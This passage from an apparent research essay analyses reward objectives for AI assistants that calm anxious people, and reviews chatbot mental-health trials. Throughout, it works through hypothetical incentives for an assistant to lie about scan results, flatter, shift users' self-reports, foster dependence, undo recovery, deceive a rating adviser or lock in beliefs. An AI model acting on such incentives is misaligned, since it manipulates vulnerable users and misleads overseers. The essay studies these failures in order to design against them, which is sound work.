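Often, though, the two effects will have a common cause. People are more easily reassured by someone they trust, and the more they trust an assistant, the more they may come to rely on it. Suppose reassurance lowers the score to 3 if the person trusts the assistant but only to 6 if they are wary of it, and the person starts out wary. The assistant can win their trust at step 1 and calm them at step 2, which earns an event reward of 50, but their trust then raises their dependence to 4.

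If the designer protects only dependence, the assistant may use trust as a means. It wins the person's trust, collects its 50, and leaves them dependent. If the designer also protects trust at its starting value, the assistant scores every plan as though the person remained wary. No plan then brings the score below 6, so the assistant earns nothing by helping. Unless the person already trusts the assistant, the designer has to choose between one that causes dependence as a side effect and one that does nothing.

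The shared route also makes the path-specific score hard to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step. The problem arises when the agent's action changes a variable that then affects the reward by both a permitted path and a forbidden one, as trust does here. To score the plan, the assistant must work out what would happen if calm responded as if trust had risen, while dependence responded as if trust had stayed low. No real person is in that condition, so no trial can observe it. A simulation can calculate the answer, but only by relying on the designer's assumptions about how trust works.

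Honest reassurance raises a similar problem. Telling someone that their scan was clear calms them by changing what they believe, and so does lying about the scan. The assistant may lie if beliefs are unprotected, but protecting them also removes its reward for telling the truth. A designer could instead calculate the reward as if the person knew the real result, so that a lie would earn nothing. But the designer would then be setting a standard for what the person ought to believe, rather than estimating what they would have believed anyway.

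In other cases there is no route to cut, because the side effect is part of the intended effect. Suppose the person is calm because they feel that the assistant will always be there. That feeling is a form of reliance, so the calm and the dependence are the same state. If the designer holds dependence at 0 in the calculation, the calm disappears too. Consoling a bereaved person can be similar, because part of recovering from grief may be thinking less often about the person who died, and the mourner may feel that as a loss. Causal graphs require the designer to divide the world into separate variables, and Farquhar and colleagues note that how to do this is often unclear. Where two changes can't be separated even in thought, somebody has to judge whether the whole change is worth having.

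### When the person reports the result

So far the anxiety score has stood for the person's actual condition. In practice, an assistant would probably rely on what the person says, and the assistant might change how they use the scale. It may persuade someone who would once have called their anxiety a 6 to call it a 3, or the person may give the lower number to please an assistant they have grown fond of. The designer then gives a reward of 50 for a person whose anxiety has only fallen from 8 to 6.

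Ward and colleagues find this incentive wherever an AI learns from human feedback. People have to see what the system did before they rate it, so its behaviour can influence the rating by changing their preferences, even in a single exchange. A second AI that advises people on their ratings may make manipulation harder, but the first AI can still influence ratings in this way, and it now has a reason to deceive the adviser as well.

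A path-specific objective could protect the person's standard for reporting. The assistant would then score its actions as if the person would still give a 6 to whatever they rated a 6 before, so it would gain nothing by changing that standard. Farquhar and colleagues include a similar case in their discussion of delicate states, where the agent could alter the physical mechanism that produces its reward. When an assistant relies on self-reports, the person's judgement is part of that mechanism.

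This protection requires a way to distinguish a change in anxiety from a change in how the person reports it. Farquhar and colleagues say that the designer must be able to observe the protected features at least partly, and that this can be hard with psychological ones. The same learning may also produce both kinds of change. A person who learns to distinguish excitement from fear may give lower anxiety scores for the same racing heart. Their standard for reporting would have changed, but a good therapist might have been trying to teach them that distinction.

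### Four outcomes in one trial

How far such effects can be separated in real people has to be tested. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured several of them together in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. In this trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people were to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a voice designed to be emotionally engaging) and one of three kinds of conversation, making nine groups. The conversations were open-ended, personal (such as reflecting on what one is grateful for) or non-personal (such as discussing how historical events shaped modern technology).

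The four outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). At the start, participants were moderately lonely, averaging 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4. After one week, their dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

At the end of the four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely on average and spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the time of year. The results therefore don't show that the chatbot relieved loneliness by replacing human company.

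The comparisons between groups are more informative. The table gives the coefficients from regressions that controlled for each person's earlier score and daily time using the chatbot. A negative coefficient means a lower score at the end.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
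| Personal conversation, compared with open-ended | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Loneliness and dependence were both lower with the voices than with text, but personal conversations were associated with more loneliness and less dependence. This is mild evidence that relief from loneliness doesn't always bring dependence. A designer may be able to choose a style of conversation that relieves loneliness without creating dependence.

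The differences are small, however, and they hold only for people who used the chatbot for the same length of time. The version affected how long people used it: 4.35 minutes a day for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. The regressions therefore leave out any harm a voice does by keeping people talking for longer. With heavier use, the advantages of the voices faded, and heavy users of the neutral voice spent less time with other people than heavy users of text did.

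People who used the chatbot for longer each day finished with worse scores on all four outcomes. But the researchers did not assign how long each person used it, so loneliness may have led to longer use, longer use to loneliness, or both.

Participants in the trial who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it at the end, with a coefficient of 0.13. But Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, so dependence may have produced the trust rather than the reverse, and they present the finding as a hypothesis for later experiments. The text version wrote empathetic messages most often (47% of its messages on average, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one), and it reminded people more often of the value of human relationships. Yet its users were more dependent at a given length of use, and Fang and colleagues suggest that its emotionally charged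 conversations may have contributed. If so, the same replies both comfort people and make them rely on the chatbot, and path-specific objectives handle this kind of shared route badly.

Other results suggest that designers could treat warmth as several separate traits. People who saw the chatbot as a friend spent less time with others and were more dependent on it, while those who thought it recognised and cared about their negative feelings spent more time with others. These are also correlations with answers given at the end of the study, so researchers would have to vary the traits separately to find out which ones lead to dependence.

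### How much human meaning a penalty needs

To use a path-specific objective, a designer has to draw the graph, decide which features are delicate and choose a natural distribution for each. Farquhar and colleagues say that deciding which features are delicate is a complicated ethical decision. Impact penalties were meant to make such decisions unnecessary, and researchers disagree about how far they can do so.

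Much of the argument took place in the comments on Krakovna's baseline post, where Krakovna writes as Vika. Stuart Armstrong used his pedestrian and pigeon example to argue for more "semantic structure", meaning information about what things are and why they matter to people. Vika replied that the example doesn't show a need for it, because killing a pedestrian removes more options than making a pigeon fly away, and measures based on options reflect that.

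Koen Holtman, who has also worked on measures of lost options, asked whether that could be enough. He imagined an AI that must drive over either one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. He doubted that adjusting the constants in a formula for lost options could capture people's particular ideas about how these lives compare.

Alex Turner replied that an impact measure can have two purposes. One is to stop a very capable AI from seizing power, and he thought a clean solution to this would need no semantic structure. The other is to prevent unwanted side effects, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He agreed that a full solution to this second problem would need semantic structure, since some effects are bad only because of what people value. He gave priority to preventing the seizure of power because he thought there was otherwise no hope of preventing a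 superhuman AI's side effects.

Vika also said that impact measures would probably need some semantic structure, though she wanted to keep it to a minimum. She thought agents might learn it without explicit human input, for example by observing how people have arranged the world. Holtman replied that human meaning often enters a penalty indirectly. If an AI's owner can press a button to show dislike, each press carries a single bit, but the owner draws on everything they know about what matters to decide whether to press it. Even a rule to keep the world much as it is contains a great deal of human meaning, because people have shaped that world. By the end, Holtman thought he and Vika disagreed less than he had first supposed.

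A task that changes a person belongs with Turner's second purpose, for which he accepts that semantic structure is needed. An assistant can make someone dependent, or less careful about their health, without seizing any power. Vika's suggestion is harder to apply to a person than to a room, since someone who asks for help with anxiety doesn't want to stay as they are. Counting options doesn't settle the matter either, since someone who becomes calmer can accept invitations they would have refused, but may miss dangers they would have noticed.

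Holtman's button would let the person supply what the designer can't, because they know far more about their own life than any list could include. But the assistant's task is to change that person, and the change may affect how they use the button.

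## Letting the person's own judgements decide

Holtman's button leaves the decision to the person. This suggests a simpler rule than any list or graph, which is that a change in someone is acceptable if they judge it acceptable. The designer then doesn't need to decide whether calm is better than caution. But the person may judge the change differently before and after it happens, so the designer still has to decide which judgement counts.

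Suppose an assistant can help an anxious person either by giving them therapy, which teaches them to face what they fear, or by flattering them by saying that their fears prove how perceptive they are. The table gives invented totals for how three versions of the person would rate each option over the whole episode.

| Course of action | The person now | The person after therapy | The person after flattery |
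|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Flattery | −5 | −10 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The judgement made before

The simplest answer is to go by what the person thinks before anything happens. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective. The agent rates every step, however late, by the evaluations the person held at the start:

maximise E[Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

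Here θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at step 0. A common way of training AI systems comes close to this. Developers build a model of what a person wants and then train the system to score highly on it. In the example, the assistant chooses therapy because the person currently rates it at 10 and flattery at −5.

Carroll and colleagues show that an agent can have reason to influence people even if it gets no credit for pleasing a person it has changed. Suppose that Bob, from their conspiracy example, already believes the conspiracy theory when the AI learns what he wants. If he later happens to lose the belief, the AI does best by converting him back, because it still serves the evaluations he made as a believer. They call this lock-in. The therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging Charlie's unhealthy patterns of thought has the same fault.

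Asking again later may not help, because a person whom the AI has kept in one state may repeat that they want to stay there. An assistant that first meets the person after somebody else has flattered them would use the last column of the table, and so would prefer more flattery (30) to therapy (2).

Lock-in can also give an agent a reason to block harmless learning. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job they do. If the person starts out caring only about delivering plates, the robot has a reason to stop them from ever putting an onion in the pot, even when the onion would raise the team's score. After handling one onion, the person might come to enjoy that job and deliver fewer plates.

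The same objective can push someone away from their starting state. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can get him to drink two units by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. His original self rates this result at 0, up from −1, so the AI frightens him, even though his frightened self rates the same result at −5.

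In the anxiety case, the person's evaluations would stay the same without the assistant, so the initial-reward objective gives the same totals as the natural-shifts objective.

### The judgement made after

People sometimes appreciate help only once they have had it. A patient who dreads therapy may be grateful for it a month later, and a rule that consults only the earlier judgement could deny them the treatment. The final-reward objective uses the evaluations that the person holds at the end:

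maximise E[Σₜ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

However, the agent can now influence which person does the judging. Therapy produces someone who rates it at 20, and flattery produces someone who rates it at 30, so the assistant flatters, ignoring the −5 from the person who asked for help. Carroll and colleagues expect this objective to encourage influence even more than adding up people's ratings as they give them. The agent would convert Bob even when planning over one step instead of three, because the believer he becomes does the rating.

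Their example of Alice is closer to everyday use. For health reasons, she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than constant encouragement does. She ends up eating badly and feeling genuinely content, but the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified. An assistant that calms anxious people could likewise soothe someone who is worried about a real danger.

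Like Ward and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues find this kind of incentive in training on human feedback, where a language model may learn to win a rater's approval by flattering the rater or hiding information.

When a person has changed their mind by learning something, their greater knowledge is a good reason to prefer the later judgement. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that values can also change through drift, choice or transformation, and argues that the later preferences are then no more informed or rational than the earlier ones. Therapy may involve both kinds of change. Someone treated for a fear of flying may learn how rarely planes crash and also come to care less about safety.

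### Requiring every possible self to agree

If neither judgement is reliable alone, the designer can require both to approve. Carroll and colleagues go further and consult every cognitive state that the person could reach. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to all of these states. Even then, some policy may be better than inaction according to all of them. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

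EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total under π, as rated by a person in state θ. A state is reachable if at least one policy gives the person some chance of entering it. The agent must choose a passing policy that is Pareto-efficient, meaning no other passing policy is at least as good for every state and better for at least one. Carroll and colleagues call the combined rule ParetoUD.

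In the example, therapy passes because its ratings of 10, 20 and 2 are all above 0. Flattery fails because both the person now and the person after therapy rate it below 0. Doing nothing always passes, but every self rates therapy higher, so the assistant chooses therapy. ParetoUD therefore lets an assistant change a person's evaluations, which the constrained objective forbids. It also compares each self's rating of a policy only with that self's rating of inaction, so the flattered person gains no extra influence by using larger numbers.

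Requiring Pareto efficiency can also prevent offsetting. Suppose that in the anxiety case the person's anxious self rates each calm step at 6, their calm self rates it at 8, and both rate an anxious step at 0. Keeping the person calm for 20 steps scores 120 for the anxious self and 160 for the calm self, while undoing the calm after one step scores 6 and 8. Both courses beat inaction, but both selves rate lasting calm higher, so the assistant can't choose to undo it. If the anxious self distrusts calm and rates each calm step at −2, both courses are worse than inaction by its ratings, and the assistant must leave the person anxious.

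However, the rule is fragile. Suppose the person after flattery rates therapy at −1 instead of 2. Therapy now fails, and doing nothing is the only course that passes. If the assistant gives therapy, the flattered person will never exist, yet that person's slight dislike of therapy is enough to rule it out.

This veto exists only because the assistant can flatter. If its developers could make flattery impossible, and nothing else could put the person in that state, the state would no longer be reachable and the rule would allow therapy again. A more persuasive assistant could turn the person into more kinds of people, each with a veto, so the rule may allow a more capable assistant to do less.

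Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings inaction may be the only policy that passes. This happens with Bob, and also with Diana, whose tired self objects to the trainer's nudges. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases developers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

The definition also has a loophole, because it uses expected totals and allows policies that choose at random. With therapy's last rating at −1, an assistant that gave therapy 29 times in 30 and flattery once would average 9.5 for the person now, 19 for the person after therapy and about 0.03 for the flattered person. It would pass, although therapy alone fails. With the original ratings, an assistant that flattered two times in three would average 0, 0 and about 20.7 for the same three. It would also pass, and would count as Pareto-efficient because any other passing policy gives the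 flattered person less. A designer could close the loophole by testing each course of action separately.

Under ParetoUD, a wiser judge can't overrule the flattered person. Some philosophers have proposed judging by an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm, but adding one to the rule would only add another possible veto. To remove the flattered person's veto, the designer would have to decide that judgements produced by flattery don't count. Carroll and colleagues proposed the rule partly to avoid specifying which kinds of influence are legitimate.

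### Preferences about one's own preferences

Perhaps the person can say which influences they accept. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes that a system should learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, and one of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Ashton and Franklin criticise both the penalty on unnatural preference shifts and path-specific objectives for ignoring such wishes. Some users welcome the changes that a recommender causes, and a system that prevented those changes could trap them in preferences they don't want. It could likewise leave an anxious person worrying more than they want to.

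People also have wishes about how they change, which Ashton and Franklin call preference-change preferences. People generally welcome changes they bring about themselves through knowledge or experience, whereas manipulation happens without their permission. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, likewise distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. In the three-person example, the person as they are now could accept being changed by therapy but not by flattery. If the designer then disregarded judgements formed through a process the person had rejected, the flattered self would lose its veto and therapy would pass even with a rating of −1.

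Carroll and colleagues concede that their model can't represent such wishes directly. In a DR-MDP, a person rates what happens in the world but not changes from one cognitive state to another. They suggest extending the model so that a person can rate those changes too.

Relying on meta-preferences gives authority back to the earlier judgement, so lock-in can return. Bob the believer might reject any process that could lead him to doubt. Ashton and Franklin reply that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they accept that a chronic illness can alter even meta-preferences, and that a recommender could aim to change a user's meta-preferences first, so that it has apparent permission to change their other preferences. They don't know how easy this would be.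 An assistant might persuade an anxious person that their wish to stay cautious is only a symptom, and then cite their agreement as permission to calm them.

Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a recommender, if it could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, should ask for the user's consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. In the anxiety case, the person could consent to a fall in their score from 8 to 3, and the designer could then add that change to the list of permitted ones. Such consent covers one named change, so it carries less risk of lock-in than the initial-reward objective, which applies the person's first evaluations to everything that follows.

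For the consent to mean much, the assistant must predict the change accurately and describe it honestly. The person must also judge a state of mind that they may never have experienced. Even well-informed consent can conflict with what the person later wants. Alice agreed in advance that the assistant should refuse her requests for unhealthy food. When she asks for fast food anyway, the assistant must either break that agreement or overrule what she wants now.

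### Changes that come about in the right way

In *Premise one* and the posts that follow it, Ammann (2023) argues that people's values can change and that some changes are legitimate while others are not. Legitimacy depends on how the change came about. In one of her examples, a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz, listens attentively for weeks and comes to love it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz after joining a cult that uses coercive persuasion and drugs. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste itself can't explain why only the second case seems wrong.

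Ammann tentatively suggests that legitimacy depends on how much people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She finds it harder to classify a third case, in which a recommender keeps showing someone jazz videos until they become obsessed with jazz.

This criterion could justify ignoring the flattered person's veto without relying on the present person's opinion. Therapy can leave the patient in charge of what they work on and when they stop. Flattery is harder to classify, because a flattered person may be free to leave at any time and never want to. An agent would also need a way to measure self-direction, which Ammann's account doesn't include.

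A reader of Ammann's post objected that some good changes may require giving up the ability to stop, just as it may be dangerous to halt in the middle of a hanging bridge. Ammann saw the appeal of this argument and accepted that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes rule out good changes, but she thought that abandoning it risked much worse outcomes. The objection matters for therapy, since a patient who could stop at the first moment of fear might never get better.

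### Weighing the selves against one another

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues for giving weight to the values of past, present and future selves when someone makes a decision. No self then has a veto. A simple version of this idea gives a weight of w to the person that a course of action would produce, and 1 − w to the person now. In the three-person example, the totals are:

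- Therapy: 10(1 − w) + 20w = 10 + 10w
- Flattery: −5(1 − w) + 30w = −5 + 35w

Therapy wins if w is below 0.6. It no longer matters whether the flattered person rates therapy at 2 or −1, because that person would exist only if the assistant chose flattery.

But unlike ParetoUD, this method needs the ratings to be on a common scale. If the flattered person rated flattery at 60 instead of 30, therapy would win only if w were below about 0.27. An assistant that could flatter in several ways would have a reason to choose the one that made the person most enthusiastic. Giving future selves less weight reduces that incentive, but it also discounts the gratitude of someone whom therapy has helped.

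### Using the person's expectations as the baseline

A different proposal relies on what the person expects rather than what they approve of. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, made it in comments on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, on which he was a guest. He and Krakovna were discussing what people experience as impact. In Shah's view, new information has an impact on someone when it changes how good they expect their future to be.

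Krakovna replied that this measures impact from all sources, whereas a penalty should measure only what the agent causes. If one passenger on a crowded bus steps on her foot and another steals her wallet, she would measure the first passenger's impact by comparing what happened with what would have happened if that passenger had done nothing, which is the stepwise inaction baseline. Shah thought it more natural to compare what an agent does with what the person expected it to do. On the bus the two baselines usually agree, because nobody expects a particular stranger to steal their wallet.

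Krakovna and Shah disagree about which baseline to use for traffic. The stepwise inaction baseline compares normal driving with all the other drivers falling unconscious at the wheel, so drivers have a huge impact on one another just by driving normally. Krakovna suggested comparing with drivers who never left their garages, as the inaction baseline would. Shah answered that the roads in that comparison would always be empty, so other drivers would have an impact just by making it impossible to drive at 120 mph. Under Shah's baseline, normal driving has almost no impact because people expect it.

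Shah was describing what people would call impact, and he did not propose using his baseline in a penalty. If a designer did so in the anxiety case, the incentive to offset would depend on how much help the person expected. The table uses the event reward of 50 and β = 1, and assumes the person expects the same score at every step.

| Score the person expects | Keep them at 3 | Calm them, then return them to 8 by step 2 | Calm them, then return them to the expected score by step 2 | Do nothing |
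|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | −45 | 50 | −100 |
| 5 | 10 | −9 | 48 | −60 |
| 8 | −50 | 45 | 45 | 0 |

If the person expects the assistant to succeed and the calm to last, the assistant does best by keeping them calm and loses reward by doing nothing. If they expect to stay at 8, the totals are the same as under the inaction baseline, and the assistant gains by making them anxious again. If they expect a score of 5, it gains by undoing only the improvement beyond what they expected. This is a serious fault in an assistant for anxious people, who may well expect little from it.

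Updating the expectation at each step would help. A person who has just become calm may expect to stay calm, so the assistant would lose reward for undoing the calm, as under the stepwise inaction baseline. But the person may also come to expect the reassuring messages and their own dependence on them, and the assistant would then lose reward for tapering the messages.

Krakovna pointed out that the expected behaviour is itself a counterfactual, and that people may find it hard to say what they expected. They may even disagree with themselves, as when someone is surprised by a friend's behaviour but feels they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that he saw no clear way to write his baseline in code.

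Expecting something is also different from agreeing to it. If the assistant told the person at the start that they would always need its messages, and they believed it, their dependence would match their expectations and bring no penalty. The designer could prevent this by recording the person's expectations before the assistant says anything, but if the person had expected no improvement, the assistant would then make them anxious again.

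## Whether a person has a do-nothing course that can be measured

A designer can ask a person what they expect, but most of the other proposals depend on how the person would have changed if the agent had done nothing, which the person can't report. In a gridworld, the result of doing nothing is easy to find out. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment and left the problem of working without one to later research.

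No such model exists for a person, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Carroll and colleagues (2024) assume that a do-nothing policy exists, though they admit it is hard to say what that policy would be in practice. They still find the idea useful for theoretical analysis, and they think developers should be more cautious about influencing people where the policy is especially hard to specify. Lindner and colleagues question whether a single course of events is the right baseline at all.

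### Three ways of doing nothing

"The agent does nothing" can mean that the person never had the assistant, that they have it but it doesn't reply, or that it helps for a while and then stops. Carroll and colleagues treat the first two as the same. Their ParetoUD rule compares a policy with taking a null action at every step, but they describe its aim as improving on a world without the system.

The choice of baseline can determine whether the assistant helps. Suppose the person would phone a friend and settle at 6 if there were no assistant, but would stay at 9 waiting for a reply if the assistant were silent. Keeping them at 3 for 20 steps then brings a penalty of 60 against the no-assistant baseline and 120 against the silent-assistant baseline. With a state reward of 5 per calm step, the assistant's total is 40 in the first case and −20 in the second. In the second case, it would score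 higher by never calming them.

Inaction rollouts assume that the agent stops midway, and Lindner and colleagues object that the forecast for an agent that jumps therefore can't include a planned landing. The same problem arises in some therapy. Suppose that facing a fear raises the score from 8 to 10 at the first exercise, and a second exercise brings it down to 3. In the first rollout the person stays at 10, so the assistant loses 2 for starting and another 7 for finishing. With an event reward of 50 it earns 41, compared with 45 for reassurance that brings the score from 8 to 3 in one step.

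Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting what the agent would do under its current policy instead. That would predict the therapy's outcome correctly, but the assistant's penalty would be even larger. At the first exercise the forecast would be 3 instead of 8, and at the second it would be 3 instead of 10, for a total penalty of 12.

### When silence does harm

Lindner and colleagues note that doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot but can be disastrous when a task needs continuous control, as in Krakovna's example of driving on a winding road. Experts could write a safe default policy for such tasks, but this takes time and isn't always feasible, so Lindner and colleagues regard the problem as open.

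A person in crisis may need continuous attention too. Suppose silence would raise their score from 8 to 10, and passing them to a helpline would lower it to 5. If the assistant lowers the score to 3 and keeps it there for 20 steps, it loses 140 measured against silence and 40 measured against the helpline. Measured against silence, the assistant loses more by helping when silence would do more harm.

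Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested the therapy chatbot ChatMind in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. The app refers users to national helplines if it detects language about self-harm or suicide, so for an app like this, a referral is a more realistic default than no reply. But to reduce the risk of distress, the trial excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, so it gives little evidence about people in crisis.

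For people on an ordinary waitlist for treatment, the do-nothing course includes any harm the delay causes. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment, and they stress that early treatment is critical to recovery.

### What a wrong baseline does

A person's do-nothing course is always an estimate, because nobody can both help a person and leave them alone. In the original anxiety case, the score would have stayed at 8 without help. On that assumption, the penalty for keeping the person calm from step 1 is 100. If the person would instead have recovered unaided at step 11, the inaction baseline is 8 for the first ten steps and 3 for the other ten, and the penalty is 50.

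The table gives the assistant's total for each course the person's score might take. The event reward is 50, β is 1, and the assistant gets the reward when the score first reaches 3, whatever the cause.

| The person's actual score | Baseline stays at 8 | Baseline falls to 3 at step 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 from step 1 onwards | −50 | 0 |
| 3 at step 1, then 8 | 45 | −5 |
| 8 until step 10, then 3 | 0 | 50 |
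| 8 throughout | 0 | −50 |

If the designer correctly estimates that the person would recover, the assistant does best by waiting, which earns 50. If the designer wrongly assumes that the person would stay at 8, waiting earns 0, because the assistant loses 50 for a recovery it didn't cause. It can instead earn 45 by calming the person at once, making them anxious again and then preventing the recovery. An inaction baseline that misses a natural recovery is the same as the starting-state baseline, so it brings back the incentive to interfere.

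The opposite mistake, in which the designer expects a recovery that would never come, is less harmful here. The assistant loses 50 by doing nothing and earns 50 by waiting until step 11 and then calming the person permanently. The person spends ten steps more anxious than necessary, but afterwards the mistaken baseline works as a target that gives the assistant a reason to keep them well.

### What controlled trials measure

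In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison, so the comparison group shows roughly how the treated group would have changed under the comparison condition.

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, studied Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model. The 210 participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot while the other 104 were on a waiting list. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, reports the average fall in depression on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27:

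| Time since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

People on the waiting list improved 43% as much as the Therabot group after four weeks and 53% as much after eight. Using the starting state as the baseline would mean attributing the Therabot group's whole eight-week fall of 7.93 points to the chatbot, which is more than twice the difference between the groups.

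But being on a waiting list differs from having no assistant. People who know that help is coming may feel better, or they may stop looking for help elsewhere. About 27% of the participants were also receiving other treatment. Some of the improvement is probably due to timing, since people who join a trial when they feel especially bad tend to feel less bad later. The trial also doesn't show what happens when an assistant stops helping, because people could still use Therabot after it stopped prompting them at the end of week 4.

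Kuta and colleagues assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks, and told the no-intervention group not to use any chatbot for psychological help. Average depression in that group rose by 0.64 points on the PHQ-9, a change small enough to be due to chance. ChatMind lowered depression by 2.67 points relative to no intervention, but by only 0.19 points relative to ChatGPT.

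Both figures describe the same app, so its measured impact depends on what people would otherwise have used. For someone who would have turned to ChatGPT anyway, the smaller figure is the relevant one. That figure is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.59 points in favour of ChatMind to 2.20 in favour of ChatGPT, and more than a third of each group didn't complete the follow-up survey.

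Palmer (2025) reports a similar pattern for a digital anxiety programme. Its effect was 1.1 standard deviations measured against the participants' own starting scores, but 0.8 measured against a waiting list. It was also non-inferior to face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy, meaning any shortfall was within a margin the researchers considered acceptable.

Few trials of chatbots based on language models are available to pool. Kuta and colleagues note that a 2025 meta-analysis of chatbots for young people included only three studies of such language-model chatbots. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds consistent short-term falls in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In one of these studies, students used Woebot, an earlier chatbot, for two weeks, while a control group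 received only information. The table lists the anxiety results in standard deviations.

| Programme | Compared with | Advantage in anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot, at 4 weeks | Waiting list | 0.84 |
| Palmer's digital programme | Waiting list | 0.8 |
| ChatMind | No intervention | 0.37, not significant |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 0.11, not significant |
| Woebot | Information only | No significant difference |

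The programmes and participants differ, so the choice of control can't account for the whole spread. Kuta's and Palmer's trials are better evidence on that point because each measured one programme in more than one way.

*The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* recommends that future trials use active comparators, meaning controls that also offer some help, to test whether eating disorder chatbots have a clinical benefit. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial that compared a version of Woebot using generative AI with a rules-based version. This design isolates the effect of the generative AI, and it let the researchers keep participants from knowing which version they had. A waiting list can't do that, because people know whether they have a chatbot. But the more closely a control resembles the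 treatment, the less the trial shows about the inaction baseline, even though it may be a better test of whether the treatment works.

### From the group to the person

The average change on Therabot's waiting list is a poor guide to how any one person would have fared without treatment. Depression scores on the list fell by an average of 2.63 points at four weeks, with a standard deviation of 6.03. If these changes followed a normal distribution, about a third of the people on the list got worse, although some of the spread is noise in the questionnaire.

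Using an average as the baseline also gives the assistant a new incentive to push people toward that average. Suppose that half of a group would recover to 3 at step 11 and the other half would stay at 8. The group's average from step 11 is 5.5, although nobody has that score. If the assistant leaves everyone alone, each person is 2.5 points from the baseline at each of the last ten steps, so the assistant loses 25 per person. It could avoid this loss by making the recovered people more anxious and the others partly calmer, until everyone was at 5.5.

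Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single courses. The penalty would depend on how far the agent changes the chance of each outcome, after allowing for all possible outside events. They knew of no working version of this. In the example, it would remove the incentive to push people towards the average, because leaving everyone alone keeps half of them at 3 and half at 8.

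However, the proportions don't show who is in each half. An assistant could calm the people who would have stayed anxious and frighten the people who would have recovered. Half would still be at 3 and half at 8, so there would be no penalty, even though the assistant had changed every person's course from step 11 on. If a designer pooled people this way, the 2024 definition of influence would have the same gap, because it also compares probabilities.

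### A random feed in place of no feed

Carroll and colleagues used a random feed in their 2022 simulation. A random feed removes the system's control over what people see, and that control might otherwise change their beliefs about what content is available.

This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of choosing the content. It is less useful for measuring the effect of having a feed, because every simulated user had one. The comparison between the two versions of Woebot was similar, since everybody in it had a chatbot.

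The random feed does have a practical advantage, because a company may be able to estimate its effects from existing records. The network that Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated records predicted fairly well how a population of users would change with random content. But when they used it to judge what a recommender showed people by the preferences they would have developed with random content, it was accurate for one recommender and badly wrong for the other:

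| Recommender trained on the learned model | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| With penalty | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Without penalty | −1.83 | 1.48 |

The ranking is still correct, but the estimate failed for the recommender without a penalty, which most needed checking. A company that checked only that recommender would conclude that its choices suited the people its users would otherwise have become, when the opposite was true.

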